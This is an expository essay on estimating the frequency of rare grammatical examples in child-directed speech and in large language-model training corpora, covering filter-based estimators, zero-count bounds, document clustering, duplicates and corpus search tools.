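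The definition of an example affects the estimate even more than chance does. Only five of Nina's fourteen questions contain a second *visible* auxiliary, such as "could" in "Where are the toys that Mrs. Wood told you you could bring home?" Legate and Yang have doubts about two of the five, which begin with "what". At the rate of the remaining three, a child would hear about 160 examples by the age of three. Legate and Yang also found ten sentences in Nina's transcripts like "If you don't need this, can I have it?", which Pullum and Scholz would include. Adding them to the fourteen gives 24, or about 1,290 by the age of three. The strictest and loosest definitions thus give estimates that differ by a factor of eight from the same transcripts.

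### Four million words of British conversation

Sampson had a much larger sample of ordinary speech. In the early 1990s, the compilers of the British National Corpus gave recording equipment to volunteers chosen to represent the population by age, sex, class and region, and asked them to record everything they took part in over two days. The recordings came to 4.2 million words, mostly social conversation. They show what people say around the house, though nobody made them to study children.

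Sampson first looked at another supposedly missing construction, verb sequences like "must have been overtaking", which the linguist John Kimball had called "vanishingly rare" in 1973. Sampson found 61 clear cases, about one in every 70,000 words, and his program certainly missed some because the transcribers often wrote "must of". At that rate, a child who hears 10 million words by the age of three hears one about once a week. Nina's disambiguating wh-questions were several times more common than these sequences.

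He also found 22 yes-or-no questions that followed an if-clause, such as "If I can eat them all tonight can I have them?", and 23 wh-questions that did so. He searched only for clauses that began with a capitalised "If", so the true number is higher. Assuming that a person hears 20 million words every three years, he estimated from the 22 yes-or-no questions that a person hears about 1,700 of them in fifty years. Linguists who think that listeners treat the main clause as a fresh start will not count any of these questions.

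But he found no yes-or-no question with a relative clause on its subject. By the same reasoning as before, finding none in 4.2 million words suggests that a child would hear no more than about seven in 10 million words, if speech to children resembles this corpus and the search missed nothing. Sampson described his searches as rough, so this limit is less certain than the calculation implies. It is still far below the limit of 110 from the transcripts of Nina and Adam. Sampson, who sided with Pullum and Scholz, conceded that they were probably wrong to think that no child could reach kindergarten without hearing questions like "Can the people who are leaving early please sit near the door?"

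Sampson did not think this helped Chomsky, because he suspected that people avoid the construction when they talk. English speakers tend to put long phrases last, and this tendency seems to be stronger in conversation than in writing. The subject before the verb is usually a pronoun or a few words. In an annotated sample of 80,500 words from the same recordings, Sampson found only 44 statements with a clause inside a subject that came before the verb. In 38 of them, the main verb was "is" or "was" and linked two descriptions of the same thing, mostly in set patterns such as "all you can do is put your belly up". Speakers can turn a statement like that into a question by adding "isn't it?"

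The numbers give his suspicion some support. If the annotated sample is typical, the full 4.2 million words contain about 2,300 such statements. Even if people had asked only one corresponding question per hundred statements, Sampson's searches should have found about 23 questions.

If Sampson is right, the missing sentences affect the fifth job as well as the fourth. A three-year-old may never have heard "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?" because it belongs to written English, which the child has not yet begun to learn. Crain and Nakayama would then have been teaching the children a bookish construction as they tested them. Sampson points out that Crain and Nakayama report no child who asked the question in a way that is natural in conversation, which suggests that something in the experiment steered the children away from these forms. However, the children still had to choose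 which auxiliary to front, and none produced the pattern that the first-auxiliary rule predicts, so his objection weakens the experiment but does not explain its main result.

### What the recordings leave out

All these estimates take a small sample of a child's day and scale it up. Lieven and Behrens (2012), in *Dense Sampling*, a guide to recording children, estimate that most long-running transcripts capture 1 to 2 per cent of a child's speech. Researchers typically visit for an hour or two every two or three weeks. Nina's transcripts are within the 1 to 2 per cent range, since 46,499 sentences is just under 2 per cent of 2.5 million.

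Tomasello and Stahl (2004), in *Sampling children's spontaneous speech*, calculated how the chance of recording a phenomenon depends on how often it occurs and how densely speech is sampled. If a child hears one disambiguating question a week, a researcher who records 1 per cent of the child's day will catch about one every two years, and has a 59 per cent chance of catching none in a given year. With 10 per cent, the researcher should catch about five a year, and the chance of catching none drops below 1 per cent. An ordinary transcript could therefore contain no such questions even if the child hears one every week.

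The spacing of recordings also matters. Perfors (2006), in *Sampling naturalistic data*, describes a conference talk in which Caroline Rowland compared recordings with a diary of one child's speech. Single stretches of less than three hours were almost useless for estimating rare forms. Four separate hours were better than one four-hour session, because people stay on a topic and repeat the constructions that go with it. Pullum and Scholz's search of one session with Nina had both problems.

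Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig and their partners have made denser recordings of several children, for five or ten hours a week and in some cases for a whole year. Lieven and Behrens estimate that this captures 7 to 15 per cent of a child's speech. Another team, the Human Speechome Project, has tried to record everything. *CAIT* (2026), a toolkit that automatically analyses the grammar of conversations between adults and children, sorted utterances from one of the dense Leipzig-style collections into broad types. Questions and complex sentences were more common in the adults' speech than in the children's. The recordings needed to count disambiguating questions are available, but the count would require finer categories.

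How much speech children hear is also uncertain. *The Power of Talk* (2016), by LENA, which makes automatic speech recorders for families, notes that Hart and Risley recorded each family for only an hour a month, or about 0.25 per cent of the child's waking time. Their 10 million words are therefore mostly extrapolation, and an hour with a recorder running may not be typical. *Day by day, hour by hour* compared hour-long videos and day-long audio recordings of the same 44 infants at six and seven months. The day-long recordings covered about ten times as much waking time but contained only two to four times as many nouns, so adults talked much more per hour during the videos. If Hart and Risley's hours were as unusual as those videos, the true total would be a fifth to two-fifths of their estimate, and 750 examples would fall to between 150 and 300. But the children Hart and Risley recorded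 were older and their method was different, so this calculation shows only how large the error could be.

Correcting for other omissions would raise the estimate. The counts for Nina and Adam cover the sentences in recorded sessions at home, but children also overhear adults talking to each other, and in some societies this is most of the speech they hear. Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, observed Tsimane families in lowland Bolivia and found that people spent less than a minute of each daylight hour talking to children under four, a quarter of the time they spent talking to others who were present. *Early language experience in a Papuan community* cites recordings of Tseltal Mayan children who heard 3.6 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour, about a third of the North American figure, and who still produced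 their first words and word combinations at the usual ages. Neither result is about question formation, but they suggest that the amount of speech addressed to a child is a poor measure of the evidence the child can use.

Recordings also tend to miss television and books. Lieven and Behrens say that the Leipzig researchers asked families to keep the television and radio off, because background noise makes speech hard to transcribe. Most of what they captured was a child playing with one or two familiar people. Missing books may matter most for disambiguating yes-or-no questions, if Sampson is right that these are normal in writing and almost absent from talk. He gives the example "Did he who made the lamb make thee?", from William Blake's poem about the tiger, which many English children meet at school. One bedtime story, which a recording of a play session would miss, might contain more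 of these questions than a year of conversation.

Pooling transcripts from many children does not solve the problem of small samples. According to *How poor is the stimulus?*, all the adult speech in the North American English part of CHILDES totals 9.6 million words, roughly what Pullum and Scholz assumed a single child from a welfare family hears by age three.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, instead tried to reproduce the whole mixture. (The lead author is Xiulin Yang, not the Charles Yang who wrote the 2002 reply.) They cite estimates that children hear between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. At 4 words per utterance and Nina's rate, that is 450 to 4,500 disambiguating questions. Their largest corpus has 100 million words, of which 38 million are transcribed speech, including 9 million from CHILDES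 and 20 million from film and television subtitles. The rest is written text such as children's stories, old books and simplified encyclopaedia articles.

An automatic filter selected 0.22 per cent of the sentences in this corpus as possible evidence for the main-clause rule, about seven times Nina's rate. Much of the difference probably comes from the filter. Yang and colleagues wanted to remove every disambiguating question from the training data, so they designed the filter to select too many sentences. By their description, it selects any apparent question in which a subject comes before a relative clause. That would include "Do you see the dog that is hungry?", where the relative clause belongs to the object and the two rules agree. To check for missed cases, they read 1,000 of the remaining questions with at least two auxiliaries and found none in which the speaker had fronted an auxiliary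 other than the first. The 0.22 per cent is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the rate in that corpus.

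## Estimating the frequency of rare examples in a large training corpus

In *Characterizing English Preposing in PP constructions*, Potts (2024) counted about 7.5 billion sentences in C4, a cleaned-up collection of English web pages. Reading them all by hand, as Legate and Yang read Nina's transcripts, would take about 2,400 years of continuous reading at ten seconds per sentence. Researchers instead estimate how often a rare kind of example occurs by having a program pick out likely cases and then checking a sample of them by hand. They also need to check a sample of the sentences the program did not select. This second check is easy to skip because it turns up almost no examples, but it often determines how reliable the estimate is.

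### From a filter to a rate

The researcher first defines the example, including the rival rule it is supposed to refute, and then builds a filter. The filter can be a string pattern that looks for particular words, a set of rules applied to the output of a parser (a program that labels the grammatical role of each word), a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model prompted to classify each passage using a written description. The filter divides the corpus into flagged and unflagged sentences. The researcher draws a random sample from each group and labels both samples by hand.

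The share of flagged sentences that are real examples is the filter's precision. The share of unflagged sentences that are real examples is called the miss rate here. (Elsewhere the term often means the share of real examples that a filter misses, which is a different number.) The estimate is

rate = (flagged share × precision) + (unflagged share × miss rate).

This is the two-group case of a standard survey formula. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) gives the general version, which multiplies each group's share of the population by the rate within that group and adds the results.

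Suppose a corpus has 10 billion sentences and the filter flags 0.1 per cent of them, or 10 million. The researcher labels 1,000 flagged sentences and finds 400 real examples, so the flagged text contains about 4 million. She then labels 10,000 of the 9.99 billion unflagged sentences and finds two real examples, so the unflagged text contains about 2 million more. The total is about 6 million, or 0.06 per cent of all sentences.

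The estimate of 4 million examples in the flagged text is fairly secure, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 4.3 million. The estimate of 2 million in the unflagged text is much less certain because it rests on only two real sentences. The Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the unflagged text could contain roughly 0.2 to 7 million examples. Finding one real sentence instead of two would have lowered the researcher's estimate by a million. She cannot tell whether the filter catches most of the examples, since its share of the total could be anywhere from about a third to over nine-tenths.

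Labelling more flagged sentences would hardly help. To minimise the total error, she should choose the number of sentences to label from each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, which here means about 29 unflagged sentences for every flagged one. The filter still saves work, because a plain random sample of the corpus would need about 30,000 labels to give as accurate an estimate as her 11,000. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports a similar saving from simulations on online comments grouped by a classifier's score. The best ways of dividing the labels among the groups saved up to half the effort, but the worst did no better than random sampling.

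She could also loosen the filter. Say a looser version flags another 100 million sentences, and 20 of the 1,000 she checks are real. That accounts for the missing 2 million, with a much better interval of 1.2 to 3.1 million. But neither version has flagged the other 9.89 billion sentences, and she still has to estimate how many of them are real.

### When a sample contains none

Suppose she reads 10,000 of the remaining sentences and finds no examples. She can bound the rate using the rule of three, which also gave the limit on yes-or-no questions in speech to children: if a sample of *n* independent sentences contains no cases, a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.) For 10,000 sentences, the bound is 0.03 per cent, or about 3 million out of 9.89 billion. So she still can't exclude another 3 million examples, half as many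 as she has already counted. To bring the bound down to 100,000 examples, she would have to read about 300,000 sentences without finding one.

For the 66,871 sentences in the transcripts of Nina and Adam, the bound was 0.0045 per cent, which allows about 110 disambiguating yes-or-no questions by the age of three. In a corpus of 10 billion sentences, the same rate would allow about 450,000. A sample nearly large enough to give a useful bound for a child's experience can therefore be far too small for a language model's.

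The rule gives only an upper bound on the true rate, which may be zero. It also assumes that the sentences are independent, which sentences in web text often aren't, and that whoever read them would have recognised an example.

### Counting a rare construction in 7.5 billion sentences

Potts wanted to know how often English writers use phrases like "Happy though we were", in which a description comes before "though" or "as". Random samples often contained none, so he wrote a very permissive string pattern, which matched 540.5 million sentences in C4, about 7 per cent of the total. He labelled 1,000 of these and found four real cases, which implies about 2.2 million in the whole corpus, or 0.03 per cent of its sentences. In a collection of 17,688 books, mostly by amateur writers, he found five in 1,000 matches, which gave almost the same rate among all sentences.

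Potts reports the C4 figure with a margin of about 63,000 either way, which is far too small for an estimate based on a count of four. The Poisson interval runs from 0.6 million to 5.5 million. To get his margin, he drew 100 of his labelled sentences at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and averaged the results. The margin is about the size we would expect if it measured only how precisely he had calculated that average. If so, more repetitions would shrink it even if he labelled no more sentences.

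Potts assumed that his pattern missed nothing, so he left out the second half of the estimator. Checking this directly would have required a very large sample. If he had read 1,000 of the 7 billion unmatched sentences and found no examples, the upper bound from the rule of three would still have been 21 million, ten times his estimate. But the assumption is reasonable for this construction, because it always contains "though" or "as", and a string pattern can find every sentence with either word. Unmatched sentences don't need to be sampled when the filter searches for something every example must contain, but questions that separate the main-clause rule from the first-auxiliary rule have no such word.

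### What a parser found in 100 million words

Yang and colleagues used a parser called Stanza to parse the text for PoSH-Bench, their collection of training corpora and grammar tests. They counted a sentence as a question if it ended in a question mark or had a wh-word or an auxiliary near the beginning. Their question filter then removed any apparent question in which a subject came before a relative clause. This removed about 25,000 of the 11.6 million sentences, or 0.22 per cent.

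A second filter targeted reflexives, which are words like "herself". In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to mean the girl. A learner could explain this by supposing that a reflexive refers to the nearest noun, but that rule fails when another noun comes between the reflexive and the word it refers to. The filter removed every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word ending in "self" or "selves". These made up 0.067 per cent of the corpus, or about 7,800 sentences.

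Both percentages are shares flagged by a filter, so one would have to multiply each by its filter's precision to get a rate. Yang and colleagues don't report checking the removed sentences by hand. They didn't need to, since a false alarm removed only one harmless sentence from the training text. As they describe the filters, the question filter would remove "When the man who lived next door came home, we ate", which isn't a question, and the reflexive filter would remove "After lunch, Mary washed herself", where "herself" correctly refers to the nearest noun.

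They did check the text left after filtering, which came to about 1.5 million sentences. It included 11,000 questions with at least two auxiliaries, and they read 1,000 of these without finding any that the filter had missed. By the rule of three, the filter could have missed no more than about 33 of the 11,000, or 0.002 per cent of all the sentences. This is a good result, since it is less than a tenth of the rate at which Nina heard disambiguating questions.

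But the check covers only the kind of question they looked at. "Where's the little red duck that Nonna sent you?" has only one visible auxiliary, like most of the examples Legate and Yang found in Nina's transcripts. If the parser had misread that sentence and the filter had left it in, it would still not have been among the 11,000 candidates. The check also gives no estimate of how many of the removed sentences were real examples, because it included none of them.

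For reflexives, the set had 5,700 candidates left. Yang and colleagues read 1,000 and found six that the filter should have removed, including "People like her don't often get themselves murdered". They scaled this up to about 30 sentences in 1.5 million and called it negligible. Given a count of six, the interval for the total missed runs from 13 to 74 sentences, or at most 0.005 per cent. The filter removed far more, 0.067 per cent. But if only a tenth of the removed sentences were real examples, the filter could have missed nearly as many real examples as it caught. The missed sentences that they print all have two nouns or pronouns before the reflexive, so the rule they describe should have caught them. The parser may have labelled some words wrongly, or the program may have applied a narrower rule than the one described.

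The 0.22 per cent is consistent with the much lower hand counts from speech to children. If one in seven of the removed questions were real, the rate would be about 0.03 per cent, the same as the hand count for Nina. The true rate in this corpus could well be higher, since most of the text is written. Labelling 500 of the removed sentences would take someone an afternoon. If about one in seven were real, the sample would estimate that share to within about three percentage points.

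### Classifiers and language models as filters

A sentence's grammar is not always enough to identify an example. In *Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena*, Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze (2024) collected sentences like "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", in which a verb that doesn't normally describe movement is used to describe making something move. "I would take that into account" has the same structure, but nothing moves. They first ran a parser over text from Reddit and kept sentences with the right structure. They then had GPT-3.5 judge 20,408 of these and hand-checked the 1,303 it accepted.

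Weissweiler and colleagues wanted as many confirmed examples as possible for their money, so it made sense to read only the sentences the model accepted. Estimating a rate would also require reading some of the 19,105 sentences the model rejected and some that the parser had discarded earlier. The parser's misses could matter a good deal. Weissweiler and colleagues warn that parsers are more likely to get rarer constructions wrong, so they made the first filter loose.

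It is tempting to measure a judge's accuracy once, on a labelled test set, and then use it to correct the flagged share in any corpus. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula for this in 1978. If *p* is the flagged share, *s*ₑ is the share of real examples that the judge flags, and *s*ₚ is the share of other items that it correctly leaves alone, the true rate is

(*p* + *s*ₚ − 1) / (*s*ₑ + *s*ₚ − 1).

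For rare examples, the formula is extremely sensitive to *s*ₚ. In the worked example, *p* is 0.1 per cent, *s*ₑ is two-thirds and *s*ₚ is 99.94 per cent, so the formula correctly gives 0.06 per cent, or 6 million sentences. If the researcher believed that *s*ₚ was 99.9 per cent, an error of 0.04 percentage points, the formula would give zero. A test set would need tens of thousands of negative items to measure *s*ₚ that finely.

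*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes this problem in its estimate of how many police crash reports document a pregnancy or harm to a fetus. About one report in a thousand does, so the judge's false alarms outnumber the real cases unless it is almost never wrong about the other 999. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that a first search had already flagged, 78 per cent of which were real cases. The two-sample estimator instead avoids the problem by measuring precision and misses in the same corpus that it describes.

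A judge can also fail by missing real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked conversations between customers and automated agents for defects. In one batch it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With *p* at zero, the correction formula gives zero or less whatever the judge's accuracy. For other batches, in which the judge flagged some conversations, the study estimates that a reported defect rate of 10 per cent would mean a true rate between 29 and 56 per cent, depending on the assumed rate of false alarms. Reading only the flagged conversations would not have revealed the missed defects.

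Many classifiers give a score instead of a yes or no, so the researcher can divide the corpus into bands by score and label more sentences from the bands where real examples are likely. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) recommends this to get a narrower interval from the same number of labels, but warns that the labelled sample no longer resembles the corpus. High-scoring text might make up a tenth of a per cent of the corpus but half of the labelled sentences. The researcher therefore has to weight the rate of real examples in each band by that band's share of the corpus before adding the results.

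### Searching open corpora

Several free tools can search corpora of this size in seconds. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes WIMBD, which counts duplicates, common phrases, document lengths and the websites that text comes from, and finds documents that contain a given phrase. *Infini-gram* (2024) searches for phrases of any length. Its index covers 5 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words into which language models divide text. The index lists the position of every token in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of "is the man who is" are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can find the first and last without reading the rest.

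Later tools need fewer computing resources or allow more flexible searches. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine, using a compressed index less than half the size of the text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a language model's answer and finds passages of it that appear word for word in the model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues stress that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. They applied the tool to OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all their training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens including the post-training data. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under a third of a second and also finds near matches, in which some words are different, missing or extra.

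For a string pattern, these tools give the flagged share exactly, which removes one source of error from the estimator. They can also fetch matching passages for someone to label. But a phrase like "is the man who is" matches the middle of "This is the man who is in charge" as well as the beginning of "Is the man who is waiting your brother?". It also finds only questions about a man. Finding the others would require a separate search for every noun, every auxiliary and every adjective that might come between the auxiliary and the noun.

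Infini-gram users can also search for passages that contain two phrases, but according to the tool's documentation, *API Endpoint*, the phrases may by default be up to 100 tokens apart, which is often several sentences. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the tool estimates the count from a random subset of documents. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero for pairs of common words, such as "birds" and "oil". A user who treated that zero as a count of the whole corpus and applied the rule of three would get an upper bound that was far too low.

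The tools also count different things. Infini-News, an index of news articles by year, counts every occurrence of a phrase, so one article can contribute several times. WIMBD can count the documents in which two terms both appear, but models are usually trained on documents cut into shorter sequences, and the two terms can fall in different ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared document counts with sequence counts and found that, for pairs of facts, the document counts were slightly too high. The difference might be larger for sentences like Lady Bracknell's about the General's Christian name, where the learner needs the surrounding text to know what "one" refers to.

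Exact search fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tried to trace code snippets to their source after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but badly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match. Near matching solves that problem but is badly suited to grammar. Yoneda and colleagues designed their similarity measure to give little weight to extra or missing words that carry little information, such as "the" and "of". The disambiguating question "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" differs from the ambiguous "Is the dog in the corner hungry?" only by "that is", so the search would probably treat the two as close matches.

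Finding a grammatical structure requires parsing the text. Most researchers cannot parse a trillion-token corpus in full, but they can parse a random sample. A filter that flags 0.1 per cent of sentences would flag about 10,000 in a sample of 10 million, which is enough to estimate the flagged share to within about 2 per cent of its value. This error is much smaller than the uncertainty about how many examples the filter misses.

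All of these methods require access to the text. The companies that build the leading models keep their training corpora secret, so outsiders can only measure rates in open corpora and assume that the closed ones are similar. The assumption is probably safe for English questions, because any large collection of web pages will contain ordinary English. It is much less safe for anything that depends on which sources a company chose, how often it repeated them, or what it wrote for post-training.

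### Examples with no typical wording or grammar

Suppose a designer wants a model to answer honestly, and the spurious alternative is to say whatever pleases the listener. The two rules agree when the truth is welcome, so a disambiguating example is an honest answer given when a lie would have pleased the listener. "I don't think the second chapter works" is such an example if the speaker means it and is talking to a novelist who hopes for praise. The same words would be ambiguous if she had asked for help finding weak chapters, because honest criticism would then please her.

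No string pattern or parser rule can pick out these answers. Phrases like "to be honest" don't help much, since people also use them before flattery. The only practical filter is a language-model judge or a classifier, which would need to work out what the speaker believed and what the listener hoped to hear. The page often doesn't contain that information, so a human reader couldn't label the passage either.

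The estimator treats the hand labels as correct, so labelling errors can undermine it. That assumption is close to true for questions with a relative clause on the subject, but careful readers looking for honest answers might wrongly accept one unflagged passage in 1,000. In a sample of 10,000, they would record about ten false examples. If the sample also contained two real ones, the estimate for the unflagged text would be six times too high. Having two people label each passage separately would show how often they disagree, but not how often they make the same mistake.

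A researcher could instead count examples only where other records supply the missing facts. Referees' reports on scientific papers are one possible source, because authors nearly always want to hear that their paper is good, and the journal's private correspondence sometimes shows what the referee thought. This would give a rate per report, but converting it to a rate for a web corpus would require knowing how often people elsewhere in the corpus face the same choice, and nobody has a filter that finds those cases.

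## Why web text is not a random sample

A researcher needs to know what her corpus is a sample of before she can put a margin of error on a rate. Suppose she wants to know how often disambiguating questions appeared in one language model's pretraining data, and she has all of that data. If a program could find every example without mistakes, the count would have no sampling error. This would be true even if the text were full of advertisements and repeated pages, because it is all the text the model learned from.

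Sampling error arises when a researcher labels only some of the sentences, as the two-sample estimator requires. *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora* accepts inference from a random sample to the larger corpus it came from. Inference is much riskier when one corpus stands in for another, such as an open corpus for a company's secret one, or newspapers for speech at home. Newspapers are not a random sample of what parents say, so no formula can give the margin of error. Koplenig (2019) argues that linguists should give up significance tests, because collections of naturally occurring language do not meet the assumptions for drawing conclusions about a whole language. His objection does not apply to a researcher who only wants to describe a training set, since she can sample it at random.

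Evert (2009) points out in *Why the British National Corpus isn't a random sample* that linguists count words or sentences but usually collect whole texts or long excerpts, from 2,000 words each in the Brown corpus to 50,000 or more in the British National Corpus. In *How Random is a Corpus?* (2006), he used a library metaphor to explain that the randomness comes from selecting the corpus, since the sentences within a text are far from random. The mismatch between the units counted and the units collected affects predictions as well as margins of error. Baroni and Evert tested models that predict from one sample how many different words another will contain, and traced the models' poor accuracy to the lack of randomness within texts.

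### Words cluster in documents

Manuel Noriega ruled Panama until the American invasion of December 1989. In news agency stories from around that time, the chance that a story mentioned him was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the chance of two in one story would be 0.006 squared, or about 1 in 28,000. Church found in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* that the actual chance of two was about three-quarters of 0.006, or 1 in 220.

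Church also split each Associated Press story from 1990 into two halves. The word "hostages" appeared in 1.5 per cent of the second halves, but in 56 per cent when the first half had used it. "Except" was about as common, appearing in 1.6 per cent of the second halves, but this rose only to 4.9 per cent when the first half had used it. How strongly a word clustered depended on its content and hardly at all on its frequency.

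"Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" is a disambiguating example because of its grammar, so such questions are probably distributed more like "except" than like "hostages". They can still cluster to some extent. Four of Nina's fourteen examples came from a single session, during a search for her toys.

The most common words cluster too. In *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, Kilgarriff (2005) randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two equal collections. For each word, he calculated a squared difference between its actual count and the count expected if the collections did not differ. This measure would have averaged 0.5 if he had assigned individual words at random instead of whole texts, but for the ten most common words it averaged 18.8.

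Even hundreds of uses of a word can be weak evidence of a general pattern if most come from one text. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, asked whether male or female novelists use the name "Matilda" more. The name appeared 577 times in 409 works of fiction, and the men's rate was nearly three times the women's. A chi-squared test, which treats every word as independent, gave a probability below 0.0001 that a difference so large would arise by chance. But the name occurs in only five of the texts, and a single book by a man contains 408 of the uses. A resampling test that treated texts as the independent units gave a probability of 0.78.

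### What a thousand documents are worth

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for trials that assign whole classes of students to a treatment. For a corpus, let *m* be the number of sentences taken from each document and ρ the correlation between sentences in the same document. The design effect is

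1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of sentences divided by the design effect. For a rare kind of example, ρ is roughly the chance that another sentence picked from the same document as a random example is also an example.

Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 documents of 100 sentences each, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. Her 100,000 sentences carry about as much information as 17,000 independent ones, and her margin of error should be about 2.4 times as wide as the usual formula gives. The table shows how the result changes with ρ.

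| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 91,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 50,000 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 17,000 |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the last row, every sentence in a document has the same label, so sentences after the first add no information. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients in a medical practice. Longer documents help little even when ρ is much lower. At ρ = 0.05, a thousand documents of any length are never worth more than 20,000 independent sentences.

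Even a small correlation within clusters can also greatly increase standard errors if the clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that with a ρ of 0.01 and 1,000 observations per cluster, standard errors are 3.3 times as large as they would be for independent observations. Kilgarriff's texts each had at least 20,000 words, so a ρ below 0.002 is enough to explain his result for the most common words.

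Nina's transcripts give a rough value of ρ for disambiguating questions. Her 56 files average 830 adult sentences, and the number of examples per file varied about 1.8 times as much as independence predicts, which implies a ρ of about 0.001. With the same ρ, web pages of 100 sentences would have a design effect of only 1.1. The estimate rests on fourteen sentences from one child's home, but it suggests that clustering is a minor problem when counting these questions on short web pages. Clustering would probably be a far worse problem for honest answers to people who hope for praise, because a page of comments from a writing group might contain dozens of them, while most pages contain none.

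The remedy is to take fewer sentences from more documents. With a ρ of 0.05, reading one sentence from each of 17,000 documents is as informative as reading 100 from each of 1,000, for about a sixth of the work. (This doesn't help when the reader needs the whole document to label a sentence.)

Clustering also weakens the bound given by the rule of three. If a researcher finds no examples in 100,000 independent sentences, the rate is at most about 0.003 per cent, so a corpus of 10 billion sentences could contain up to about 300,000 examples. If clustering makes her sample equivalent to only 17,000 independent sentences, the corpus could contain up to about 1.8 million. She also can't tell how examples cluster from a sample that contains none, so she has to get ρ from another source.

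### Resampling whole documents

If her sample contains a reasonable number of examples, a researcher can resample whole documents instead of estimating ρ. She draws documents at random, with replacement, until she has as many as she started with, and calculates the rate in this new collection. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Because each document keeps all its sentences, the results reflect any clustering.

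*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) explains why documents are the right unit. Adding one document to a corpus changes a comparison of word counts far more than adding the same number of words drawn independently. Milošević and Perovic (2026), in *Change-point analysis of textual data*, tested the idea on simulated documents, using methods that detect changes in word use over time. They set the methods to give false alarms in 5 per cent of cases where nothing had changed. When each document had its own mixture of topics, the methods that assumed independent words exceeded that rate, and resampling whole documents was the only method that didn't.

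The difference was just as clear in real text. Milošević and Perovic tracked the words "topic", "cluster" and "learn" in 68,542 abstracts of machine-learning papers from 2007 to 2025. Using methods that assume independence, they would have reported a change in all nine periods they tested. When they resampled whole abstracts, they found a change in only four.

Resampling by document has two weaknesses. First, it can give too narrow a range when few documents contain an example. If only two documents in the sample contain one, the new collections will mostly contain between zero and five such documents, while the Poisson interval for a count of two goes up to 7.2. For counts this small, the Poisson interval for the number of documents with an example is safer. Second, the documents may not be independent. Pages from one website often share an author, subject or layout, so resampling whole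 websites can be better.

### Copies, templates and repeated passes

Suppose an online shop's software prints "Is the product you are looking for out of stock?" on a million pages. Each copy is a disambiguating example, because the question starts with "is", while the first auxiliary in the matching statement, "The product you are looking for is out of stock", is "are". In the previous section's imaginary corpus, which had 6 million examples in 10 billion sentences, this one sentence could make up a sixth of the examples.

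A web template used by many shops can put the same sentence on a million pages. If the corpus is the model's training set, the researcher should count every copy because the model processed them all, although it could have memorised the words without learning a rule. If the corpus stands in for English in general, the million copies reflect a single decision by one web designer. A useful report would therefore give the number of distinct examples as well as the total. Researchers should also treat all the pages with the template as one cluster when they calculate the margin of error, even if the pages come from different shops.

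Developers usually remove duplicates before training, so a count has to come from the version of the corpus that the model was trained on. Removing exact copies would not remove sentences made from a template in which only the product changes ("Is the camera you are looking for out of stock?"), because each one is a different string. These sentences still vary much less than a million questions written by a million people would.

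Training can also change the rate of examples without changing the text. Developers often give some sources more weight than others, so a model may be trained on the books in its corpus several times but on the web pages only once. Suppose a tenth of the 10 billion sentences come from books, and these contain half of the 6 million examples. If the model is trained on the books four times, it processes 13 billion sentences, including 15 million examples. The rate in training is then 0.115 per cent, almost double the 0.06 per cent in the stored corpus, although there are still only 6 million distinct examples. Outsiders who search an open corpus need to know these weights to work out the rate in training, and for closed models the weights are usually not public.

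### How pages get into a corpus

The contents of a web corpus depend on which pages its developers collect and which they discard. *Know thy corpus!* (Sharoff, 2020) compares three large pretraining corpora. One of these, OpenWebText, consists of pages whose links Reddit users had upvoted at least three times, and it contains a lot of American political news. In its word frequency list, "trump" comes between "why" and "news". Another, UkWac, came from a crawler that followed links through British websites. It has more material about education and government services, partly because those sites put up fewer technical obstacles to crawlers.

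Some of the text these methods collect is hardly language. In 2004, website owners competed to come top in Google's results for a meaningless phrase, "nigritude ultramarine", and enough of their pages ended up in ukWac to make "nigritude" unusually frequent there. Tables of ships also inflated the frequency of the abbreviation "HMS" by repeating it.

Sharoff limited how much any one text could add to a word's count, with a cap based on how often the word appears in other texts that contain it. This lowered the count for "library" in ukWac from 375,084 to 277,385, mainly by discounting programming manuals that repeat the word. The correction makes sense for compiling a list of the core words of English, but not for working out what a model trained on ukWac had processed, because the model would have processed the manuals in full.

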